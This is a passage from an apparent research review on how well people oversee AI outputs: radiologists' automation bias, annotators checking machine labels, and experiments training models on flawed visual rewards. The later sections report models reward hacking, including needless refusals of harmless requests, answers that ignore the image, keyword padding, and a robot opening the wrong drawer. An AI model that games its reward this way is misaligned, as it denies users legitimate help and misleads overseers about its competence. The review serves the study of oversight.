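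| Source of first opinion disclosed (Sossavi and colleagues) | Correction rate | 13.6% | 19.1% |

Developers can take the first remedy further than hospitals can. They could record the rater's first answer as the verdict and never ask for a revision. They could ask the rater whether there is a fracture, without showing the AI's claim "There is no fracture", and let software compare the answers. In Bernstein's study, the radiologists missed only 2.7 percent of the mislabelled cancers when they had not seen the label. This method works for claims that can be checked with a neutral question. It would be much harder for a long description, because a list of questions can itself reveal what the AI claimed, and someone has to think of questions about the details the AI left out.

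#### Showing where the AI looked

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, had the largest measured effect. In Pesapane's experiment, they roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed the AI's wrong ratings, whether the AI's rating came first or second. Inexperienced readers improved most, with their rate falling from 41.7 to 20.0 percent when the AI's rating came first.

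There are two reasons to doubt that heatmaps would work as well elsewhere. The radiologists always did the heatmap session last, after seeing the images twice. The researchers had also altered the ratings of a working AI system. If the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, they could have contradicted the false ratings, whereas a heatmap from an AI that had misread the image might not. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

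In Bernstein's study, adding boxes removed about 40 percent of the extra misses caused by the false labels, even though the mislabelled cancers had no box. Boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled "Abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved readers effort on those images, which left more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes was always the last of the four, so practice or growing suspicion could also have produced the improvement.

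#### Explanations and confidence

Well-written explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which ten readers considered 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from OpenAI models. Better-written explanations were associated with lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and higher odds of accepting an incorrect one (1.71). In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed a chest tumour but gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise almost halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

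If overseers reward explanations in this way, training will favour persuasive explanations for false claims as well as for true ones. The same study found that readers made better use of suggestions when the model's confidence was high. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has also suggested showing the probability of each output. A confidence score can help overseers focus on doubtful claims, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Training that rewards a model for sounding certain can weaken this link between confidence and accuracy.

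The overseer's confidence can also mislead. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. Developers who give more weight to confident verdicts could end up favoring those in which the rater relied on the AI.

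#### Warnings, training and accountability

Simple warnings have often failed to stop readers from following incorrect AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed such advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Khoobi and colleagues also told the readers in their study that the AI might make mistakes, but every reader got this warning, so its effect is unknown.

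The evidence on training is similarly incomplete. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through written cases with advice from a language model, and half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it helped.

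People may also go along with an AI because disagreement feels risky. In Bernstein's study, radiologists sent fewer healthy patients for CT when they believed the AI's result would not be kept on file, although the difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. According to RSNA, Dratsch thinks that feeling accountable for one's own decisions can reduce automation bias. These could both be true if people become more careful when held accountable for errors but more compliant when held accountable for disagreeing with the AI. Raters whose pay or standing depends on agreeing with an AI would then have a reason to comply, while scoring them on planted errors with known answers would give them a reason to be careful.

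Hospitals can also keep the AI's answer hidden until the human has finished. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that compares each completed report with the X-ray to look for findings the radiologist left out. Among 25,104 X-rays, reviewers confirmed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1 percent, or about 25. The software can't bias the original reading because the radiologist has already completed it, though it can still bias the person who decides whether an alert is right. That person has a specific place to inspect and can compare the AI's claim with the radiologist's report.

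## Annotation studies: the cost and accuracy of checking visual labels

Much of the data that trains vision models comes from annotators, people who label images and videos. An annotator can make a label from scratch, for example by outlining every dog in a photograph, or check a label that a machine proposes. Checking a simple label is far quicker than making one, but checking a detailed label can take just as long. In that case, the main benefit of checking is a fuller or more accurate label.

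### Checking boxes instead of drawing them

In *We Don't Need No Bounding-Boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) trained a system to locate objects in photographs without anyone drawing a box. The system proposed a box, and an annotator accepted or rejected it. The system then retrained on the accepted boxes and proposed new ones for the remaining images. Each decision took about 1.6 seconds, while drawing a good box usually took around half a minute. Some images needed several rounds, but total annotation time fell by a factor of six to nine, and the final system was almost as accurate as one trained on hand-drawn boxes.

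Annotators could check boxes quickly because they had one object to look at and a loose standard to apply. A box passed if the area it shared with the correct box was at least 50 percent of the total area the two covered. A yes therefore meant that a box was roughly right, but didn't show exactly where the object's edges were.

### The two checks behind SAM 3

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe checking on a much larger scale. SAM 3 is a Meta model that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in an image or video. To produce training data for it, one AI model suggests phrases for an image and another draws the outlines, or masks. Two checks follow:

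- **Mask verification:** An annotator accepts or rejects each mask, depending on whether it fits the phrase and outlines the object well.
- **Exhaustivity verification:** A different annotator decides whether the accepted masks cover every matching object in the image.

The exhaustivity check requires someone to search the whole image for objects the machine left out. If an object is missing, a person adds it by hand. This helps catch omissions that overseers could overlook if they worked only from a list of claims.

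The team trained AI checkers on human verdicts about 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. It then timed four ways of labelling the same food and drink images, a subject neither SAM 3 nor the AI checkers had trained on. The times are in seconds per phrase, and the average assumes that 88.5 percent of phrases match nothing in the image, as in SAM 3's main training set.

| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
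|---|---|---|---|
| Person draws all masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| Person edits draft masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People make both checks, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI makes both checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving annotators drafts to edit cut annotation time by only 4 percent. Dividing the work into separate checks cut it by 44 percent, but most of that saving came from phrases that matched no object. When the object was present, they cut it by only 12 percent. If half of the phrases had matched an object, the overall saving would have been about 23 percent.

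Claims of absence were slow to check here too. Annotators working from scratch needed more than a minute to confirm that an image did not contain a particular food, partly because they had to look up unfamiliar items. AI checkers cut this to 6 seconds by deciding most cases without a person.

The AI checkers more than doubled throughput, but it is less clear whether they maintained quality. Carion and colleagues scored each checker against the majority verdict of several annotators. On mask verification, the AI checker agreed with the majority 77.7 percent of the time and an individual person 75 percent. On exhaustivity, the figures were 81.1 and 81.8 percent. The researchers infer that all four methods give labels of similar quality. But a model trained on millions of human verdicts may be good at predicting the majority verdict even when it is wrong. The researchers also report that on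 a new subject, the AI exhaustivity check is typically worse than a person's until it has trained on a few thousand examples. In the food and drink test it had no such examples, so the 23-second method probably missed more objects than the 50-second one.

With videos, checking and correcting machine drafts took longer than working from scratch. Annotators who worked from scratch spent about 38 minutes on each phrase and tracked an average of 2.52 objects. Those who corrected drafts spent about 54 minutes and tracked 2.76. The extra time came to about an hour per additional object, compared with an average of 15 minutes per object from scratch. Carion and colleagues explain that the drafts drew attention to places where annotators might otherwise have overlooked something.

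### Experts who critique video captions

A caption makes many claims at once, and some of them concern events that last a fraction of a second. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, developed a method called CHAI for checking such captions. They used it on about 4,000 clips, typically around six seconds long. Each clip has separate captions for its subjects, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work. The method works as follows:

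1. Annotators label visual features that are easy to overlook, such as camera shake or a shift of focus. The full list has more than 200 features.
2. A vision-language model drafts a caption with the help of these labels.
3. An expert compares the draft with the video and writes a critique, which states what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption to follow the critique. If the result is still wrong, the expert revises the critique and the model tries again.
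5. A reviewer checks the critique and the final caption, and corrects any remaining errors.

In one example, the draft described an aircraft flying from left to right and producing a large white cloud. The expert pointed out that the aircraft was flying from right to left and that the cloud was already there. The draft also described a towed object as the aircraft's nose.

The experts took about 15 minutes per video, and the final captions averaged 405 words. In a pilot study, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, also took 15 minutes but wrote only 110 words. This comparison makes checking look more productive than it was, because the crowd workers were untrained and the experts started from model drafts that already averaged 395 words. The experts also wrote critiques of about 220 words per video, twice the length of the crowd workers' captions, although an AI system helped with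 the writing. The 15 minutes also appear to exclude the time annotators spent labelling features on a separate platform in step 1.

Accuracy is a better measure of the experts' contribution. Cen and colleagues had their best annotators rate samples of captions from 1 to 5, where 5 means nothing needs to change. The crowd workers' captions averaged 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the final captions 5.0. But the raters had learned the same guidelines as the people who made the captions, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

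The experts' work varied considerably between the five parts of a caption:

| Part of the caption | Score of the draft | Rounds of critique | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Scene | 3.8 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Motion | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Spatial layout | 3.3 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Camera | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2 |

Spatial layout was the hardest part and took a third of the time. One common problem is that "left" can mean the subject's left or the viewer's. If a man facing the camera moves to his left, he moves towards the right of the picture. Models usually describe camera work badly, but it looks easy in the table. The drafts probably did well because people had already labelled the camera's movements, so part of the checking work had been done earlier.

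#### Training and pay

More than 600 people applied to work on CHAI. About 20 became caption writers, and around eight of those became reviewers. A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy on tests. Cen and colleagues describe this training as their largest cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos. The 15 minutes per video therefore includes only the time it takes to check a video once someone is trained.

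Pay depended on the accuracy of the annotator's work. The amounts are for a set of 10 videos, with 50 captions:

| Lowest accuracy on any task | Annotator earns | Reviewer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $35 | $15 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 |
| 70% or less | $25 | $25 |
| 50% or less | $20 | $30 |
| 30% or less | $15 | $35 |

The two payments always add up to $50, so the reviewer gains what the annotator loses. At 15 minutes per video, an annotator who earns the standard $30 makes about $12 an hour.

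This scheme gives reviewers a reason to keep looking when errors are rare, but it also makes them more inclined to flag, so they may object to harmless wording. To limit excessive flagging, CHAI lets annotators appeal and has managers inspect reviewers' work at random. A reviewer whose work has major problems must redo the batch, and three such incidents lead to suspension. A remaining weakness is that reviewers earn least when they check the best annotators, whose few errors are probably the hardest to find.

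### What faulty critiques do to a reward model

Cen and colleagues also measured how the quality of the critiques affects training. They trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the drafts, critiques and final captions. One of its tasks was to serve as a reward model by judging whether a caption was accurate. They tested whether it scored the final caption higher than the draft on videos it had not seen in training. Before this training, the model was right only 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

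| Critiques in the training data | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, after review | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques, before review | 73.1% |
| Errors named but not corrected | 67.2% |
| Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 62.0% |
| Some corrections left out | 56.6% |
| False corrections | 47.1% |
| Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5% |

A reward model trained on false corrections performed slightly worse than chance. If developers trained a captioning model on its scores, they would be about as likely to reward the faulty draft as the corrected caption.

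However, the false and missing corrections came from GPT-4.1 editing the experts' critiques, not from careless people. It made critiques false by replacing a correct point with a plausible wrong one or adding an invented point, and made them incomplete by removing a point. When that was the only point, GPT-4.1 wrote instead that the caption needed no changes, so the training data included approvals of drafts that experts had found faulty. Tired or hurried raters would probably make fewer errors, mainly on difficult details. The 56.6 and 47.1 percent figures therefore reflect widespread bad feedback, which may have a much worse effect than ordinary lapses.

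The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed critiques is more informative about oversight because it involves real human mistakes. Even after months of training, the experts made enough errors that skipping the review raised the reward model's error rate in ranking pairs from about 10 percent to 27 percent. Part of this difference may be due to the test itself. The captions it treated as correct had also been reviewed, so a model trained on reviewed work could have learned the reviewers' preferences as well as becoming more accurate.

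The 67.2 percent result suggests that it matters whether critics supply the right answer. The critique "The man is not wearing white" gives the model less to learn from than "The man is wearing black, not white". Cen and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of the critiques of video answers in MM-RLHF, an earlier dataset, name a problem without giving enough information to fix it. Asking for the correction also gives developers some evidence that the critic watched the video, since someone who hasn't watched it can't reliably supply the colour of a shirt.

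### Errors in standard datasets

Widely used datasets contain many label errors that their makers did not catch. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had crowd workers recheck them. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The paper estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels across the ten sets were wrong, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. These are minimums because nobody rechecked the labels that the software did not flag.

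A label error rate of 6 percent may be tolerable when a model is learning broad categories, but it makes small improvements harder to measure. If a model is right on 97 percent of images, most of its apparent errors at that rate could be errors in the labels.

Detailed descriptions have more room for error than single labels. Cen and colleagues had their best annotators rate at least 20 captions from each of eight well-known video datasets. The table gives the scores, again out of 5, for three of those datasets and for CHAI.

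| Dataset | Source of the captions | Motion | Spatial layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4Video | AI | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| PE-Video | AI drafts with human edits | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| TUNA-Bench | Trained experts | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| CHAI | AI drafts with expert critiques and review | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The videos differ between datasets, so small differences in the scores mean little. The raters also applied CHAI's own guidelines, which penalised captions for omitting camera details that the datasets' makers may never have asked for. But some of the low scores reflect plain errors. Even the experts behind TUNA-Bench often wrote that the camera was moving when it was only turning, and PE-Video's editors did not correct captions that confused a person's left and right hands.

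### How fine detail drops out of labels

Annotators often disagree about small details, so dataset makers who want consistent labels have an incentive to leave those details out. This happened during the development of *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for models that judge answers about images. Three annotators decided whether each answer was correct, and in pilot rounds all three agreed on 61 percent of answers. After the team told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement rose to 75 percent. For specialist subjects, the team recruited experts at $250 an hour, about 20 times what a CHAI annotator earned.

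Three people tossing coins would agree 25 percent of the time, so it helps to convert these figures to a scale that allows for chance. One such scale, for yes-or-no verdicts, is

$$\alpha = 1 - 2D$$

where D is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. Coin-tossing gives an average of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Whenever three people are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree. D therefore fell from 0.26 to 0.17, and α rose from 0.48 to 0.67. The annotators may also have improved with practice over the pilot rounds, so the new instruction may not deserve all the credit.

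Some of the objections the instruction removed were noise. In the pilots, for example, annotators had objected to an answer about liquid on a garage floor because the picture didn't show whether it was water or oil. The instruction also added a requirement to reject answers that left out too much, such as "this is a photo of a person" when the task was to describe the image in detail.

But an annotator who looks only for major errors may also pass an answer that gets a clearly visible background detail wrong. Used as rewards, such verdicts would not penalize a model for inventing minor details. Similarly, a judge may lose marks on a benchmark for correctly rejecting an answer over a small error. Yasunaga and colleagues also discarded comparisons on which the three annotators all gave different answers or the majority saw no difference. This makes the benchmark more reliable but leaves out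 cases that people find hard to judge.

Similarly, SAM 3's annotators could reject a phrase if it was too vague, or if they still weren't sure after some research whether the object was there, as can happen with animal species. Carion and colleagues say this made the labels more consistent. It also means that a model using these labels is trained on few of the cases that people found hardest.

#### Disagreement about invented details

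Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, studied how well annotators agree on the kind of error that an overseer of image descriptions has to catch. Three annotators read each of 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian, and marked every false passage. Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of the answers. The other 1,600, some of them translated, came from human writers who had deliberately included a mistake.

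In one case, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked part or all of the answer as invented, but one marked 90 characters, another 111 and the third all 168. Averaged across the three pairs of annotators, the text both marked was about 59 percent of the text either marked. A training method that penalises individual words would get a different signal from each annotator.

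Annotators agreed most on the answers with deliberate mistakes and least on a random sample of the models' answers. Developers who test raters with planted errors may therefore overestimate the raters' reliability, because the errors models make naturally seem harder to agree on. This is not a firm rule, since agreement also varied considerably with the language and with the model that wrote the answer. Annotators sometimes found nothing wrong even in an answer that a writer had made false on purpose.

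The study's annotators judged whether an answer was true of the image and did not count omissions as errors. This makes the task easier, but a reward built on such labels would favour short, safe answers unless it also gave credit for detail.

### Better instructions or more checking

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, tested whether the extra checks that annotation companies sell are worth the money. They compared 57,648 object outlines by 924 annotators from five providers, and the work of 34 quality checkers. The companies' annotators did better than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform. But the companies' own quality checks improved the outlines only marginally, if at all, while better instructions improved them substantially. How much a check helped also depended on the characteristics of the image, so Rädsch and colleagues see a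 case for checking only selected images.

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch et al., 2022), adding example pictures to the instructions improved the labels, while adding only more text did not. The study examined 14,040 images labelled by 156 professional annotators and 708 Mechanical Turk workers. A picture can show where the edge of an object lies in a blurred image, which is hard to describe in words.

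The weak effect of the companies' checks seems to conflict with CHAI, where review raised the reward model's accuracy by almost 17 points. However, the studies measured different things, since *Quality Assured* scored labels and CHAI scored a model trained on its own labels. The checkers may also have differed, since CHAI chose its reviewers from its best annotators and paid them more when they found errors.

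Another possible explanation is that checking and instructions correct different kinds of error. If the instructions are unclear, the annotator and the checker may misunderstand them in the same way, and the checker will then approve the mistake, which limits the value of a second overseer. CHAI's experts and reviewers had detailed definitions with example videos and months of practice, so more of their remaining errors were probably slips that a second person could notice. If so, developers should improve the instructions before paying for a second check.

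### Anchoring on pre-filled labels

Pre-filled labels can save time and make annotators agree more often, but some of that agreement may come from annotators following the same suggestion. The evidence for this anchoring is less direct in annotation studies than in the reader studies that compared radiologists with and without AI advice.

ImageNet's history suggests that even a bare category name can anchor an annotator's judgement. Its makers searched the web for each category and asked crowd workers whether the resulting images belonged to it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, argue that workers accepted plausible but wrong labels because they did not see the alternatives. Someone who sees a small dog and the name of one terrier breed may well say yes, but might choose a different breed from a list. Asking about one label at a time also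 hides cases where several apply, and more than a fifth of ImageNet's images contain objects from more than one category.

The errors left in PE-Video's captions are consistent with editors anchoring on the AI drafts. About 200 people edited the drafts, with instructions to remove invented details and correct inaccurate ones, but one finished caption still described a green sheet of paper on a screen as a device with a green screen. The editors might have made the same mistakes without a draft, though, and nobody had them write captions from scratch for comparison.

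The SAM 3 experiments are somewhat encouraging. Annotators who received draft masks for images worked almost as long as those who started from scratch, which suggests they didn't simply accept the drafts. In the video experiment, the drafts helped them find more objects. A suggestion that an object is present shows the annotator where to look, so it can prevent omissions. A suggestion is more dangerous when it points to the right place but describes the object incorrectly, as with the green paper.

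CHAI reduces the risk by having people label the easily missed features before any draft exists. The draft then has to build on those labels, which protects better than asking people for a first impression they can abandon once they see the AI's answer. But the labels cover only the features on the list, so a false claim about anything else, such as the number of people in the scene, still reaches the expert in a fluent caption.

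### Fatigue over weeks and months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) found that the quality of annotators' work stayed very stable over time, although one would expect it to decline because they may repeat the same task thousands of times. The study examined nine million annotations by Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom had worked for months. They had described images, answered questions about them or checked other people's labels.

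The researchers then varied how accurate work had to be to count as acceptable. Workers did not adjust their effort to the standard. Those who already met it carried on as before, and those who fell short tended to leave. A worker's first five tasks were enough to predict their long-term quality. Developers may therefore gain more from selecting annotators carefully at the start than from watching them for exhaustion.

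These workers could stop whenever they liked, as could the breast screening radiologists whose detection rates did not fall over long sessions. The annotators in the study by Mickus and colleagues also worked at their own pace, each handling about 1,250 answers in a month. They could go back and change earlier verdicts, which let them correct the kind of slip that caused many misses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Annotators with hourly quotas or a live video feed may not stay as accurate.

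Stable quality over months also doesn't rule out a decline within a single sitting, or a decline in catching rare errors. Suppose 5 percent of an AI system's claims are false and an annotator never rejects a true one. If the annotator's catch rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 99 to 97.5 percent. Someone who tracked only that overall figure could easily overlook the change, although the annotator would now be approving 50 percent of false claims instead of 20 percent.

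## Training experiments: what models learn from faulty visual rewards

The most direct way to measure the effect of a flawed reward is to train a model on it and check the model's behaviour against something more reliable. Two experiments from 2023 did this with human verdicts on image descriptions. Most later experiments use automated rewards, which cost less and let researchers choose the flaw.

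### Comparing answers and correcting them

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid crowd workers $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. For each one, they showed a worker an image and two answers from the vision-language model LLaVA. They asked workers to choose the answer with fewer invented details, and to consider helpfulness only to break ties.

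Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and then trained LLaVA on its scores. Although the instructions put accuracy first, LLaVA learned to write longer but no more accurate answers. Its score on a general test of conversation and description rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on 96 questions designed to make models invent details stayed at 1.8. The researchers blame the reward model, which started from the same weights as LLaVA and so had the same trouble matching text to images. It could easily learn that workers tended to choose longer answers, but it often couldn't detect the invented details they had objected to.

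To address this problem, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model five human-written captions of each image, or a written explanation of the right answer. The score on the invention test rose to 2.1, but the team also introduced penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with known answers, which may explain part of the gain. The test is also questionable because GPT-4 graded the answers from text alone. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94 percent of the cases they checked, but a second team found that it could not reliably detect inventions this way.

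In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite only the false passages in about 1,400 answers, instead of comparing answers. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages each. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers.

Yu and colleagues explain the advantage of corrections by splitting the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts:

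$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Y_p is what the person cared about, such as accuracy. Y_s is any superficial feature that tends to accompany preferred answers, such as length, and Y_n is random variation in wording. When an annotator compares two answers, a single choice reflects all three. Suppose one long answer misreads a clock and the other describes a chair that isn't there. The annotator's choice doesn't show the model which of the many differences mattered or what the correct time was. A correction shows both, and because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged, it nearly eliminates differences in Y_s and Y_n.

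Corrections should also limit the harm from errors that the annotator overlooks. An overlooked error appears in both the original and the corrected answer, so training does little to encourage or discourage it. When annotators instead choose between two answers, an invented detail they overlook can make an answer look more informative and help it get chosen.

People checked the trained model's answers to 146 prompts and found inventions in 55.5 percent of them, down from 74.7 percent for the model Yu and colleagues started from. Ordinary training on human-answered questions about images accounted for half of this improvement, lowering the figure to 65.1 percent by itself. But training on 200 corrections reduced inventions about as much as training on roughly ten times as many of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. This result fits CHAI's finding that critiques work better when they include the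 right answer.

### Rewards that a model can earn without looking

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested several automated rewards on models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model saw an image and a request, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers compared three rewards:

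1. The outcome-only reward depended on whether the request was risky and whether the response contained a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".
2. The answer-aware reward also gave points for using the same words as a reference answer.
3. The evidence-aware reward added points for naming things on a list of what the image showed, and subtracted points for words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer.

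The outcome-only reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and took away 3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave 1.5 points for answering and took away 1.5 for refusing. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the model's estimate of the chance of risk is above one in three. In the main training set, 234 of 649 requests were risky, or 36 percent. A model that ignored both the image and the request could average about 0.12 points by refusing everything, compared with −0.12 by answering everything. A model that answered a harmless request received the 1.5 points whether or not the answer was true.

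After training, a larger vision-language model judged whether each response was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic answer that ignored the image. The table shows the share of responses it judged to be reward hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

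Larger models hacked less, but size did not make the outcome-only reward safe. The judge considered 54.9 percent of the 32B model's responses worse after training with this reward than before. With the answer-aware reward, the model improved slightly on average, but 26.4 percent of its responses got worse.

A high hacking rate could mean that the model behaved badly before reward training and never improved, so Yao and colleagues looked only at responses that earned more reward than the model's earlier response to the same request. They call the share of these responses that involved hacking the newly rewarded failure rate. It exceeded the overall hacking rate for both the 2B and 32B models, with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, which means that the gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses.

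Yao and colleagues conclude that training created failures. The measure alone doesn't quite establish this, because the earlier response may also have been a failure. The judge's comparisons with the earlier responses are stronger evidence. Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's average score fell by about one point on a ten-point scale while its reward kept rising.

The team found a milder version of the problem when training on questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, the reward rose 4.7-fold during training while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

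#### Checking the evidence with keywords

The evidence-aware reward, which includes visual evidence, led to more hacking at every model size than the answer-aware reward, which ignores the image. The evidence-aware reward's list of visible things had about 19 entries per image, and a model could earn reward by mentioning them without using them. For example, it could refuse a harmless request and earn reward for adding that the image contains knives. The differences were only 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, and 2.2 points is about seven of the 320 test responses. The consistency across all four model sizes is therefore more convincing than any single difference.

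On the chart questions, the researchers replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that judged whether the image supported the response. The hacking rate was 8.5 percent, down from 10.0 percent with the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but they tested the two checkers on different tasks. The chart checker was also the same model as the final judge, so the trained model may have improved partly by learning to satisfy that judge. All the rewards in the study were automated, and no people graded the results.

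The training algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request. The hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent with GRPO, a common algorithm, and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO, another algorithm. They think GRPO dilutes extreme rewards, so the model takes longer to discover the shortcut.

### When a video model stops using the video

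A model can also lose visual grounding even when the reward grades its answers correctly. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8B model on multiple-choice questions about videos. Nine-tenths of the reward was for the right answer and one-tenth for the right format. Repeatedly during training, Xu shuffled the frames of separate test videos and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it had with the frames in order. A model that guessed at random among the five options after the shuffle would repeat its earlier answer about 20 percent of the time.

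The model kept its answer in 75 to 78 percent of cases for the first 16 steps of training. The figure jumped to around 91 percent between about steps 16 and 24, then stayed there. A second run with a different random seed showed almost the same jump.

The title overstates this result, because shuffling leaves every frame intact. A model can identify the colour of a car from shuffled frames, and as it gets better at such questions, shuffling should change its answers less. The jump shows that the model relied less on the order of events, but it could still have been using the images.

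Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video.

| Size of penalty | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu suggests that most of the lost accuracy had come from guessing without watching the video, but the reward design could also explain the loss. With a penalty of 1, the model earned nothing in total for a correct answer if it also answered correctly when the frames were shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. The model therefore earned more reward by answering wrongly on any question that didn't depend on the order of events. A fairer penalty would apply only to questions that can't be answered from shuffled frames.

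The penalty also worked better when it started early. Xu applied a penalty of 1 for 50 steps, starting from different points in the unpenalised run. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60 percent when the penalty started before the jump, but stayed between 78 and 88 percent when it started well after. The late penalty might have worked with more time, since in a longer run with the penalty from the start, the share rose to 89 percent before falling to 67. Even so, developers who want a model to keep relying on the video would do better to test for this reliance from the first few steps than to wait for the finished model.

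### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Robotics experiments can measure the effects of a faulty reward more precisely, because a simulator records every object's true position. Luo and colleagues used this data to study a failure that two common safety checks miss. The checks are whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether the robot improves at its task during training.

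Their main experiment went as follows:

1. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open.
2. Before reward training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts. In another 14.1 percent, it failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer further open instead.
3. Robometer, a reward model, looked at eight images from each attempt and estimated the probability of success. The robot trained on these estimates for 5,040 attempts.
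4. For comparison, other copies of the robot trained on the simulator's own record of whether they had completed the task.
5. The researchers tested every trained robot from the same 512 starting situations and used the simulator's record to classify the results.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
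| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. All five robots that trained on Robometer's scores got better at opening the middle drawer but also opened the wrong one more often, which someone tracking only success would have missed.

Robometer also looked accurate overall, but it did little better than chance on wrong-drawer attempts. The probability that a random success scored higher than a random failure was 0.850, but it fell to 0.539 when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. These attempts had little effect on the overall figure because they made up only about 17 percent of the failures. In most of the other failures, the robot made very little progress, and Robometer easily gave those a low score.

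The reweighting formula explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Robometer gave them average scores of 0.64 and 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts, so training replaced low-scoring failures with a mixture of the two. Robometer's scores seemed to depend on whether a drawer opened, not on which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

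#### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The untrained robot chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. The researchers therefore predicted that training would favour the decoy when it was in the second position, but not in two other arrangements.

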